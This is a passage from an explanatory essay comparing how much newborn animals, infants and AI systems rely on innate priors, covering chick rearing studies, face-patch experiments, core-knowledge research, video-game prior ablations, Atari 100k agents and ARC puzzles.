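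Hasson and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the brain learns in a fundamentally different way from artificial networks. They argue that both adjust huge numbers of parameters to fit a dense sample of the world, and that both handle new cases by their similarity to old ones. They allow that the genome may impose "exceptionally strong priors", but they think some of the apparent gap comes from comparing different tasks. The face-recognition network FaceNet trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, whereas a person knows about 5,000 faces. They predict that the same network would perform more like a person if it trained on 5,000 people and a few million images, though that is still a lot of images.

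Dupoux and colleagues suggest that the genome can also influence what data the learner gets. Infants' preference for faces, they say, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. A detector for that shape would take very little genetic information, yet it would ensure that an infant spends many hours looking at faces. They propose that evolution also fixed the rules for switching between watching, acting and replaying memories. Development affects the order of learning too. Infants start with blurred vision and muscles that tend to move together, which keeps early learning simple, and particular brain circuits change most easily during critical periods. Dupoux and colleagues concede that fixed switching rules may seem extreme, given that people pick up new ways of learning at school, but reply that a fixed controller can still direct attention to a teacher and learn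 from what the teacher says. They have so far only outlined this design.

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch. By this he means that the initial connections there are no more useful for behaviour than random ones. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem, contain innate circuits for hunger, pain, fear and social instincts, and these supply rewards and other training signals to the rest of the brain.

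When a child touches a hot stove, for example, innate circuits produce the pain and pull the hand away. The cortex starts with no information about stoves, but it learns to predict the pain from the sight of one. Byrnes doesn't regard this as a blank-slate theory, because the learning algorithm, the large-scale layout and the training signals are all innate. He compares the inherited part to the code AI researchers write before training a network. Such code would fit easily into a few megabytes.

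The main anatomical evidence is that the cortex looks much the same throughout. Zador notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, and some neuroscientists think the whole cortex consists of copies of one basic circuit. But circuits with similar wiring can store very different information. Two language models with the same design, one trained on English and the other on Japanese, would look identical to anyone who examined only which units are connected.

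Experiments on ferrets provide stronger evidence. Neuroscientists in Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the brain's relay station for sound. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eye, and many of its cells came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. The researchers trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When only the rewired side of the brain could detect a light, the ferrets still went to the spout for lights. The auditory cortex could therefore learn a job that evolution had not prepared it for, although the ferrets' vision through it was less sharp than normal and its map of edge angles was less orderly.

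Areas of the cortex differ before the senses can have shaped them, which is evidence against Byrnes's view. Different genes are active in different areas, and in mice, changing the activity of one regulatory gene, Emx2, makes the visual area larger or smaller. Regional patterns of gene activity form even when a mutation keeps the usual input fibres from reaching the cortex. Long-range connections also appear early, and brain scans of newborn monkeys already show orderly maps of the visual field across many visual areas. In children, the connections of one patch of cortex at age five, before they could read, predicted where an area specialized for written words would be at eight. Reading is far too recent for humans to have evolved an area for it, so connections that predate reading must have determined the location. But five years of seeing and hearing may have shaped those connections too.

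Most of these findings are compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis, which allows genes to set the layout of the cortex and different learning settings for each area. It also allows learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and help to order visual connections, so a newborn's orderly map may be partly learned. Refuting his hypothesis would require showing that the detailed strengths of cortical synapses carry useful information that did not come from neural activity before or after birth, which is very hard to measure. The arithmetic favours a weaker version of his claim, in which genes set the layout and the rules while experience supplies most of the detail.

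Dupoux and colleagues' notation makes the disagreement precise. They write φ for the information in the genes, which sets the starting state of a system that learns by observing (A_0), the starting state of one that learns by acting (B_0), and the fixed controller (M). Evolution adjusts φ according to how well the animal does over its whole life. Citing Zador, they say that no animal starts from a random network, so A_0 and B_0 already contain something useful. In these terms, Byrnes's hypothesis is that the cortex's A_0 and B_0 contain almost nothing useful, and that evolution mainly shaped the controller and the learning rules.

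### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution

The same question underlies the dispute over what pretraining corresponds to. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that a newborn zebra's ability to run shows that evolution can somehow encode a brain's weights in DNA. He called pretraining "this crappy evolution" because engineers can't rerun evolution and instead train models to imitate internet documents to get a starting point with knowledge and intelligence built in.

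Patel objected that the genome is too small to store the knowledge itself, so evolution must have found an algorithm for acquiring it. Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the weights, but replied that pretraining also does more than store knowledge. While a model learns to predict text, it develops internal procedures for recognizing patterns and learning in context. Karpathy would like to remove most of the memorized knowledge and keep these procedures, which he calls the cognitive core. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it when given something unfamiliar.

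If he is right, the useful product of pretraining might be small enough to resemble a genetic inheritance. The house-number experiment slightly supports this, since a 92-fold compression kept all the benefit of earlier training. But the networks in that experiment were tiny, and nobody has isolated a cognitive core in a large language model.

In his later essay, Patel proposes instead that evolution found good loss functions and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of a network and how much each training step changes its parameters. In his view, the adjustment of parameters corresponds to lifetime learning, and researchers play the role of evolution when they redesign the system. Dupoux and colleagues likewise assign that role in present-day AI mostly to the research community. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy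 for how humans will create AGI* (2021), expects automated searches to tune a handful of settings, but within learning algorithms that people have designed. He doesn't count such tuning as support for the analogy with evolution.

Zador, whose position is closer to Karpathy's, writes that training a network from random weights has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning, and that "supervised evolution" would describe it about as accurately as "supervised learning". This would partly explain why networks need so much data, because counting only the data a person receives in a lifetime leaves out the experience of their ancestors.

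Patel's second objection, which doesn't depend on the size of the genome, is that a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill. If trillions of tokens of pretraining only brought a model level with a newborn, or even with an educated adult, it should then learn new skills from about as little data as a person needs. A programmer, he writes, doesn't need a hundred different professors to learn another programming language. The objection is weaker for learning in context, but it applies fully to skills that the model has to keep.

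## What newborn animals and infants know before experience

Genome size limits what an animal could inherit, but finding out what it does inherit requires experiments on young animals. Researchers can test an animal at birth, before it has learned much, or raise it in controlled surroundings so that they know everything it has seen. For behaviour that the young might copy from their parents, researchers can have foster parents raise them. Zador describes deer mice that were raised by foster mothers of a closely related species but still dug burrows like those of their biological parents.

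None of these methods rules out learning before birth. A human fetus hears its mother's voice, for example, and newborns prefer that voice to a stranger's.

A domestic chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent to feed it, so experimenters can hatch it in darkness and choose the first thing it sees. Raising a human baby in the dark would be unethical. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that monkeys, rats and pigeons have to grow up with a caregiver. The caregiver then becomes part of what they see.

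### What chicks and babies prefer to look at

*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) describes an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness were shown a few moving points of light. In some animations, the points moved as if attached to the body and legs of a walking hen. The chicks approached these more than points that didn't move like an animal, although they had never seen one. They were equally drawn to points that moved like a cat, a potential predator, so the preference was not specific to hens.

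Other preferences are just as broad. Inexperienced chicks approach a stuffed hen's head, but *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that they also approach a stuffed duck and even a polecat. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled versions with the same colours. Chicks also favour simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed, and *A spontaneous gravity prior* reports a preference for shapes that move upwards, which inanimate objects seldom keep doing. However, *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) found no preference for stable body orientation, another plausible sign of life.

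These priors contain very little information about hens. They direct a chick's attention to things that are probably alive, and the chick then learns the details by imprinting, the process in which a young bird becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees early in life. In a farmyard that object is nearly always its mother. The priors therefore reduce the data a chick needs mainly by selecting what it learns from.

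Human babies have similar preferences. Within hours of birth they follow a moving face-like pattern with their eyes for longer than a scrambled one. Researchers disagree about how specific this preference is to faces. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* describes newborns who preferred any pattern with more elements in its upper half, which would be enough to pick out most faces. *Origins of Knowledge* cites experiments in which face-like patterns held newborns' attention better than other top-heavy ones. Even this more specific preference could come from little more than the T-shape detector that Dupoux and colleagues propose.

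### One object seen from new angles

In a study published in 2013, Justin Wood tested whether chicks can recognize an object after very little experience of objects. He raised each of 35 chicks alone in a white box with screens for two of its walls. In the first week the chick saw only one object, a virtual shape on a screen that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week Wood showed this object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the object it had imprinted on than near the unfamiliar one.

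Wood showed the familiar object from its original range of angles and from 11 new ones, testing each range 14 times. The test was hard because changing the angle often altered the image more than changing the object did. The chicks were right in 79 per cent of trials with the original view and 69 per cent with new views, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Wood concluded that the newborn brain comes with powerful machinery for recognizing objects from any angle.

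His laboratory later gave neural networks the same views. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) built a copy of the box in video-game software, moved a virtual camera around it and trained convolutional networks on the recorded images (*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*). Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended this to more kinds of network (*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*). Each network trained on unlabelled views of a single object. Some learned to give similar outputs for two altered copies of an image, such as a blurred one and a recoloured one. Others did so for images less than a third of a second apart, which usually show the same thing from slightly different positions.

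The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs to tell the two objects apart. The classifier learned from labelled images covering 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, then had to identify the object in images from the twelfth.

| Convolutional network | Correct before training (%) | Correct after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive images | 52.5 | 77.2 |
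| 10 layers, learning from altered copies | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies | 76.1 | 80.3 |

These scores are not directly comparable with the chicks'. The 34-layer network beat their 69 per cent before it had learned anything, partly because the convolutional design is a prior and partly because the classifier had labelled examples of both objects from nearly every side, which no chick had. With a classifier trained on only one range of angles, the better networks still scored about as well as the chicks. In a version without labels, a second network learned to redraw the familiar object from the first network's outputs. It then redrew new views of that object more accurately than views of the unfamiliar one, as expected if the first network had learned to recognize the object. This result held for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers.

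Transformers, the design behind most language models, are the more important test because they have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and must learn which parts of an image to relate. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023), a transformer that learned from successive images scored 7.3 percentage points below a convolutional network. It still generally matched or beat the chicks, so the convolutional prior was useful for this task but not necessary.

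The amount of data was also modest. If a chick takes in ten images a second, as both teams suggest, the largest training set of 80,000 images equals a little over two hours of looking. A chick that sleeps half the time would take in about 3 million images in its first week. However, the networks went through their images 100 times, making 8 million comparisons. They therefore seem more efficient than a chick if one counts new images, but less efficient if one counts learning steps.

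Pandey and colleagues withdrew Wood's conclusion and now argue that a general ability to learn from sequences is enough, without innate knowledge of how objects look from different angles. The networks show only that the skill can be learned from this experience, but the chicks' failures suggest that chicks do learn it. Chicks raised with an object that moves too fast or too jerkily recognize it poorly. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognized objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of them, even when they had been raised with a drawing.

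A chick has to choose where to go as well as recognize its object. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put 312 simulated animals in the virtual box and let them learn by moving around. All the chicks in the comparison imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the simulated animals did. In the test with new angles, 87 per cent of the chicks recognized their object, compared with 5 per cent of the simulated animals. But the simulated animals received rewards for finding novelty, which is nearly the opposite of a chick's urge to stay close to something familiar. This difference makes the result weak evidence about how well chicks learn to see, though it is good evidence that the right innate drive matters.

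### Learning before the eyes open

Newborn visual systems are already partly organized. Early areas respond to edges and later areas to shapes, and cells in later areas respond to larger patches of the scene. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested whether the waves of activity that cross the retina before birth could produce this organization. They simulated the waves using parameters measured in chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of the simulated waves.

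The untrained transformers had none of the three features, and the trained ones developed all three. When the researchers scrambled the order of the images, the features did not appear. Scrambling leaves each image intact, so the transformers must have learned from how the waves move.

The study goes too far in concluding that genes need not play a central role in organizing the visual system. Genes build the retina that makes the waves, and the brain needs a learning rule that treats successive images as related. In effect, evolution supplies training data as well as a learner. This would let a small genome pass on a prior using little genetic information. The study also checked only three broad features, so genes could determine others.

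### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Monkeys and people have face patches, small visual areas of the brain that respond much more to faces than to anything else. They appear in nearly the same places in every individual, which makes them look like innate modules. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether they are innate by raising three monkeys that never saw a face.

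According to Harvard Medical School's *Face Value*, people wore welding masks when they bottle-fed and played with the infant monkeys, so that the monkeys would not see faces. Room dividers hid other monkeys, although the infants could hear and smell them. Brain scans then showed no face patches, while areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. Unlike normally raised monkeys, these monkeys also did not look at faces more than at other things. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that even after they saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as usual. This suggests a critical period, though three monkeys are a small sample.

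The experiment is strong evidence against a face module that forms without experience of faces. It doesn't rule out an innate preference for looking at faces, which would normally provide that experience. An earlier study found that Japanese macaques raised without seeing faces preferred faces to objects when they first saw faces. Differences in rearing or testing might explain the conflict between the two studies, but nobody has settled it.

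*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* describes brain scans of people blind from birth as they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. The part of the brain that usually contains the face area responded more to the faces. These people had felt real faces before, including their own, but had never seen one. Something other than visual experience must therefore have determined the location, probably the region's inherited connections with the rest of the brain.

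Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from an artificial neural network's training images. The network could still tell faces apart, and some of its units responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than in a network trained with faces. It had apparently gained most of what it needed from general visual learning. Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019), in *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, similarly argue that face areas develop by the same rules as the rest of the cortex.

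### Core knowledge in human infants

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants have several innate systems of core knowledge, each specialized for one subject. One represents objects as solid things that hold together, move along continuous paths and affect each other only on contact. Others represent agents as pursuing goals, numbers as approximate quantities, and places by their distances and directions. In 2007, Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed a further system for representing social partners. On this account, core knowledge is limited, but children build on it as they learn.

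Infants can't answer questions, so researchers study what they expect by measuring how long they look at events. The researchers show an infant one event until it loses interest, or just introduce the situation, and then compare how long it looks at a possible and an impossible outcome. If it looks longer at the impossible one, they infer that it expected something else.

Renée Baillargeon used this method in 1987 with 24 infants aged about four and a half months. They watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they were bored. She then placed a box behind it. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and in the other it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they were already bored with that movement. When no box stood in the way, infants showed no such preference.

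In 1992, Karen Wynn tested the understanding of number in 32 five-month-olds. Some saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, these infants looked longer at one doll than at two. Infants who had instead seen a hand take away one of two dolls looked longer at two dolls than at one.

Both findings are disputed. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants looked longer at the full swing of the screen even when it was possible, perhaps because it contained more movement. The same group failed to repeat Wynn's result in three experiments. A later meta-analysis of 550 infants did find a modest effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Even if the effect is real, it may not involve arithmetic, because an infant that keeps track of two individual dolls will notice when one is missing.

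Claims about infants' social judgement have replicated less well. In 2007, all of 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for a puppet-like character that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed another down. When 37 laboratories repeated the test, 49 per cent of the 567 infants in the final analysis chose the helper. The work on objects measured looking time rather than choice of toy, so this failure does not discredit it, but it does show how misleading small samples of infants can be.

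The infants' age is a more basic problem for the argument about innateness. At four and a half months, a baby has been awake for roughly 1,200 hours. At the ten images a second used for the chicks, that is more than 40 million images, about 500 times the largest training set in the chick simulations. Dupoux and colleagues cite infants' surprise at impossible events as an example of learning by observation. They also mention that infants can tell monkey faces apart at six months but lose this ability by nine months as they specialize in human faces. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) raises a similar challenge about geometry. On a test that Spelke had helped give to children aged three to six, transformers scored higher than the children and had difficulty with the same kinds of problem. The transformers had learned from far more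 pictures than a child's books contain, so their results show only that such knowledge can be learned, not that children learn it.

Tests on newborns avoid most of this problem, and their results are mixed. Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues reported in 2009 that 16 newborns, on average two days old, heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables and looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. Newborns could tell apart numbers that differed threefold but not twofold, so the sense of number they seem to have is very coarse. They do worse with objects. Four-month-olds who see the two ends of a rod move together while a block hides its middle seem to take it for one rod, but in early tests newborns responded as if it were two pieces. Spelke's side can reply that innate abilities may mature after birth, as teeth do, and that newborns see poorly. That is possible, but then failure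 at birth can't count against the theory, and infants who succeed months later don't provide much support for it.

### Languages that children made

Many deaf children invent gestures to communicate at home when their hearing parents don't sign. Researchers call these gestures home sign. In a 1998 study, Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children combined gestures into sentences and ordered them consistently, usually putting the thing acted on before the action. Their sentences were more like those of the children in the other country than like the gestures of their own mothers, who mostly used one gesture at a time.

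The children produced structure that their input lacked, which is direct evidence of a prior. But home sign has only a small vocabulary and a simple grammar, and it doesn't give its users everything that an established language does. Four Nicaraguan adults who had used only home sign all their lives could not reliably match sets of more than three objects exactly, although they handled money and lived among people who count. They could estimate quantities, as core knowledge predicts, but apparently needed number words to represent larger numbers exactly.

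A full language developed from home signs in Nicaragua. Starting in the late 1970s, new schools in Managua brought hundreds of deaf children together. Teachers focused on lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success, while the children merged their home signs into a shared system. Each new group of young children learned this system from the older ones and changed it.

Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek measured one of these changes in 2004. They asked 30 signers, ten from each of three successive groups, to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Nicaraguans who could hear showed the rolling and the descent in one movement when they gestured while speaking, and the first group of signers usually did too. The later groups tended to use one sign for rolling and another for going down. Although the cat rolls and descends at the same time, separate signs can be recombined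 to describe things that roll upwards or slide down. Signers who joined the community as young children made the change, and older signers mostly did not adopt it.

So children do more than copy the language they receive. It is less clear whether this requires a prior specific to language. Hearing adults who have to describe events with gestures alone also settle on a common order, even when their spoken languages use different ones. In experiments where each adult learns an artificial language from the previous adult's attempts, the language develops reusable parts over several rounds, although nobody intends it to. A general preference for patterns that are easy to learn and reuse could explain much of what happened in Managua. But the age effect fits the evidence from late signers that young children's brains are especially ready for language.

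### Why a running foal proves little

The more tightly experimenters control early experience, the simpler the innate knowledge they find tends to be. For objects, faces and numbers, the best evidence supports a few broad preferences, a rough sense of quantity and a tendency to link things that occur close together in time. Genes can clearly specify more detail in some cases, such as the shape of a mouse's burrow, but that detail helps with only one task.

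A foal can run within hours of birth, but there is no reason to expect it to learn an unfamiliar puzzle from fewer examples as a result. Finished behaviour at birth does not lead to general intelligence. Spiders, which Zador notes are born ready to hunt, can do more at birth than people can, but they are less intelligent.

The contrast with human babies also arises partly because species are born at different stages of development. In 2009, Martin Garwicz and colleagues compared 24 mammal species, measuring the time to first steps from conception instead of birth. Adult brain size then predicted most of the variation, and humans, who walk at about a year old, fit the same pattern. A foal spends eleven months in the womb and has a much smaller brain to develop, so its early walking reflects its maturity at birth more than how much it inherits.

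## People and machines on the same games and puzzles

Tests on adults can measure how much priors help but can't show which ones are innate, because adults bring decades of learning as well as what they were born with. Researchers have hidden the cues that adults rely on in video games and measured how much slower the players became. They have also built similar knowledge into a program to find out whether it would learn as fast as a person.

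### Hiding the cues people rely on

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked 40 people to play a simple platform game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Without any instructions, they finished in just under a minute with about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with arbitrary textures in place of the pictures, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A curiosity-driven agent, which also earned rewards for reaching situations it could not yet predict, needed about 4 million inputs for each version. Replacing the pictures therefore cut people's advantage over the agent from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

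For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They recruited 120 new players online for each version and told them only to finish as quickly as possible. The versions below all had the same layout and shortest route.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
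|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings swapped | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Similarity hidden | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The researchers hid meaning by turning the key, the door and the dangers into plain coloured blocks. Only 42 of the 120 players then fetched the key first, whereas nearly everyone had done so in the original game. Swapping the meanings, so that the enemy looked like a coin and the key like a spike, was worse than removing them. The researchers hid affordances, the actions that things allow, by filling the empty space with textures resembling ladders and platforms, so players could not see where to stand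 or climb. To hide similarity, they also gave every platform and ladder a different look. The decoys were extra coloured blocks that covered all the platforms. Rotating the whole game by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

When the researchers hid all the object cues at once, players moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve the game only by memorizing it. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it understates the effect of hiding the cues.

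Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important of these priors is the idea of an object as something worth exploring, followed by similarity. They point out that infants acquire the priors in roughly the same order. Infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but take about a year and a half to recognize individual objects quickly or tell a safe step from a cliff. The ranking is less certain because the researchers combined some of the changes. The game with decoys also hid meaning, and the game without similarity also hid affordances. Hiding meaning added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and the decoys added another 3.4. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity added another 2.9, so losing each of the four cues slowed players by about the same amount.

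To check whether the altered games were just harder to see, the researchers ran the curiosity-driven agent on altered versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. The agent took about as long as on the unaltered game when they hid meaning, objects or affordances. It needed nearly twice as many steps when they removed similarity, probably because its convolutional design biases it towards treating similar-looking patches alike. These results are averages over only the training runs in which the agent succeeded.

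Hiding the object cues slowed people about 11-fold. If it slowed them as much in the small game, they would need some 33,000 inputs, still more than 100 times fewer than the agent. Part of this remaining advantage must come from priors that the experiment did not remove. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that a game has a goal. They probably also expected progress to lie upwards or to the right. The researchers, who had played an earlier version hundreds of times, had great difficulty with one that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys.

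The experiment can't separate evolved priors from those that players learned in childhood, because hiding a cue from an adult makes the prior useless whether it came from genes or from experience. People obviously learn what keys and doors are for, but the origin of the tendency to explore distinct objects is less clear. The controlled-rearing experiments on chicks and monkeys test whether a prior develops when the animal has no chance to learn it.

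Priors also hurt performance when they don't fit the game. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in plain view and hid other rewards in empty space. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### Building the priors into a program

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave a program called EMPA built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, modelled on core knowledge in infants. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, each played by 20 people. Every object appeared as a block of one colour, and the colours were assigned differently for each player, so nobody could tell what an object was for by looking at it. People still learned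 most of the games within 1,000 actions.

EMPA starts with a language for describing games. A description gives each type of object a way of moving, such as staying still, flying in a straight line or chasing something. It also specifies what happens when two types touch (one may push, destroy or pick up the other) and which type has to disappear for the player to win or lose. With only ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. Picking one takes about 125 bits, far fewer than it takes to set the millions of parameters in a neural network.

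As it plays, EMPA gives each description a probability based on how well that description explains what has happened. It deliberately causes collisions it has not yet seen, because these provide the most information about the rules. It then uses the most likely description to simulate the results of possible actions, and breaks distant goals into steps, such as reaching a key before a door.

The researchers measured learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels a player completed, multiplied by levels completed per action. EMPA did better than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90. A standard deep reinforcement-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a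 key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The standard agent took 250,000 steps to solve the first two levels and had not solved the third after a million.

EMPA needed more than its knowledge about objects. It failed at many games when the researchers replaced its directed exploration with mostly random actions, and it also failed when they removed parts of its planner. In Chollet's terms, EMPA was given priors about how to learn as well as knowledge priors. The experiment therefore supports a better learning method about as much as innate knowledge as an explanation for human efficiency.

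EMPA also had two large advantages over a person. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image. More importantly, the researchers wrote the games in the same language EMPA uses to describe them, so the correct description of each game was among its possible hypotheses from the start. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. They attribute people's priors to a combination of evolution, development and culture, but don't settle how much each contributes.

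### Two hours of Atari

The standard agent that Tsividis and colleagues used was a poor representative of what machines can do without human priors, because its designers had not built it to learn from little data. A test called Atari 100k is fairer. It allows an agent 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, on each of 26 old video games. Researchers convert each result into

(A − R) / (H − R),

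where A is the agent's score, R is the score from random play and H is a person's score. Random play gets 0 and the person gets 1. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the human scores are a professional player's averages. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) says that the player could practise under the same limit as the agents.

An agent called EfficientZero was the first to beat the human reference on both the mean and the median score. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160. DQN, the best-known early Atari agent, had reached 2.20 and 0.959 on the same games with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero needed much less data because its method was better, not because it had any built-in notion of keys, enemies or ladders.

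*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 2.428 and the median to 1.286. Its agent learns a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. The agent turns each screen into a compact internal state, predicts the next state and reward for several possible actions, and searches ahead through these predictions before it acts. After each real step, it compares the state it predicted with the one it reached, so it learns even when the score doesn't change. As its model improves, the agent repeats the search on old experience and learns more from the same data.

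The mean overstates the agent's lead. Its scores on Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix were roughly 14, 12 and 7 times the human level, and together they make up more than half of the total. Without them the mean would be about 1.3. These games reward fast and precise reactions, which a program may have regardless of how quickly it learns.

People still scored higher than the agent on 11 of the 26 games, sometimes by a very wide margin. In Private Eye, a detective game, the person scored 69,571 and the agent 100. In Seaquest the scores were 42,055 and 1,974. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the agent scored zero. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that Freeway gives a reward only for a complete crossing, which random moves will almost never produce within the limit, whereas a person who sees a road tries to cross it. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that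 has to surface before its air runs out, which most people already know about submarines. The experiment by Dubey and colleagues suggests that priors should matter most in situations like these, because a player who has them knows what to try before any reward arrives.

Freeway also shows that such a prior may need very little information. For that game alone, *DyMoDreamer* made the agent's choices far less random, to stop it wandering back and forth early in training. This one setting partly substituted for a person's idea of crossing a road, though the researchers had to know which game needed it.

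Later agents have not clearly improved on EfficientZero V2's overall scores. *DyMoDreamer* reports a mean of 1.566 and a median of 0.713, above Dreamer, a rival design that also learns a world model. Another new agent, described in *NASDAQ* (2026), scored 1,183 on Alien and 4,880 on Battle Zone, compared with 1,558 and 14,433 for EfficientZero V2. *Mixture-of-World Models* used a single model for all 26 games and reached a mean of 1.104. An earlier design, trained separately on each game, reached 1.142 in the same researchers' tests. Learning the other 25 games does not seem to have helped the shared model learn a new one faster, whereas people expect experience with one video game to help with the next.

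A network that starts from random parameters can therefore match a person after the same two hours of practice on games with frequent rewards, although the person has had a lifetime of other experience. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks always need vastly more data. However, a score after two hours doesn't show how quickly the player improved. In the games Tsividis and colleagues used, people were competent within a few minutes, when most agents are still acting at random. Engineers have also spent years refining their methods on the same 26 games, a kind of outer loop that the two hours don't include.

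### Children and networks learning the same categories

Five-year-olds have had less time than adults to learn their priors. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught 24 children aged five to seven and a convolutional network the same made-up categories. The members of a category, such as "modis", had the same shape, size or surface pattern. Each child saw six pairs of objects, each pair for six seconds. The experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six of the pairs and said only "Look at these!" for the rest. The child then had to pick out the modis from 12 new objects.

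The researchers also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. In the easy condition, an object that belonged to the category differed from one that didn't only in the feature that mattered. In the hard condition, they differed in other ways too. These were the percentages correct with a single labelled pair, where guessing would give about 50:

| Defining feature | Children, easy pairs | Network, easy pairs | Children, hard pairs | Network, hard pairs |
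|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | 53 | 79 | 60 |
| Pattern | 100 | 68 | 81 | 72 |
| Size | 69 | 91 | 56 | 100 |

The children needed only one label to learn categories based on shape or pattern, and more labels did not reliably help them. The network's score on shape with easy pairs rose from 53 to 80 per cent when it had six labels. The network did better than the children on size. Even with six labels, the children got only 48 per cent right on the hard pairs, while the network made no mistakes. Neither learner was more efficient overall, and each learned quickly when the category fitted its priors. The children's priors favour shape, which is usually a better guide than size to what an object is called.

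The children may have learned this preference, since by the age of five they know thousands of words, many of which name things that share a shape. Qiu and Leong cite earlier work in which simple networks learned a preference for shape from only three or four examples. Their own comparison was also less even than they intended. The network went through its images 200 times and, unlike the children, received a signal indicating whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair were of the same kind.

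### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

In 2019 Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A test of learning has to assume some priors, and Chollet published a list of the ones his test assumes. *On the Measure of Intelligence* says these priors should be as close as possible to core knowledge, so that the test gives people and machines a fair starting point. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes core knowledge as something all people share and typically acquire before the age of four. The test therefore doesn't depend on whether that knowledge is innate.

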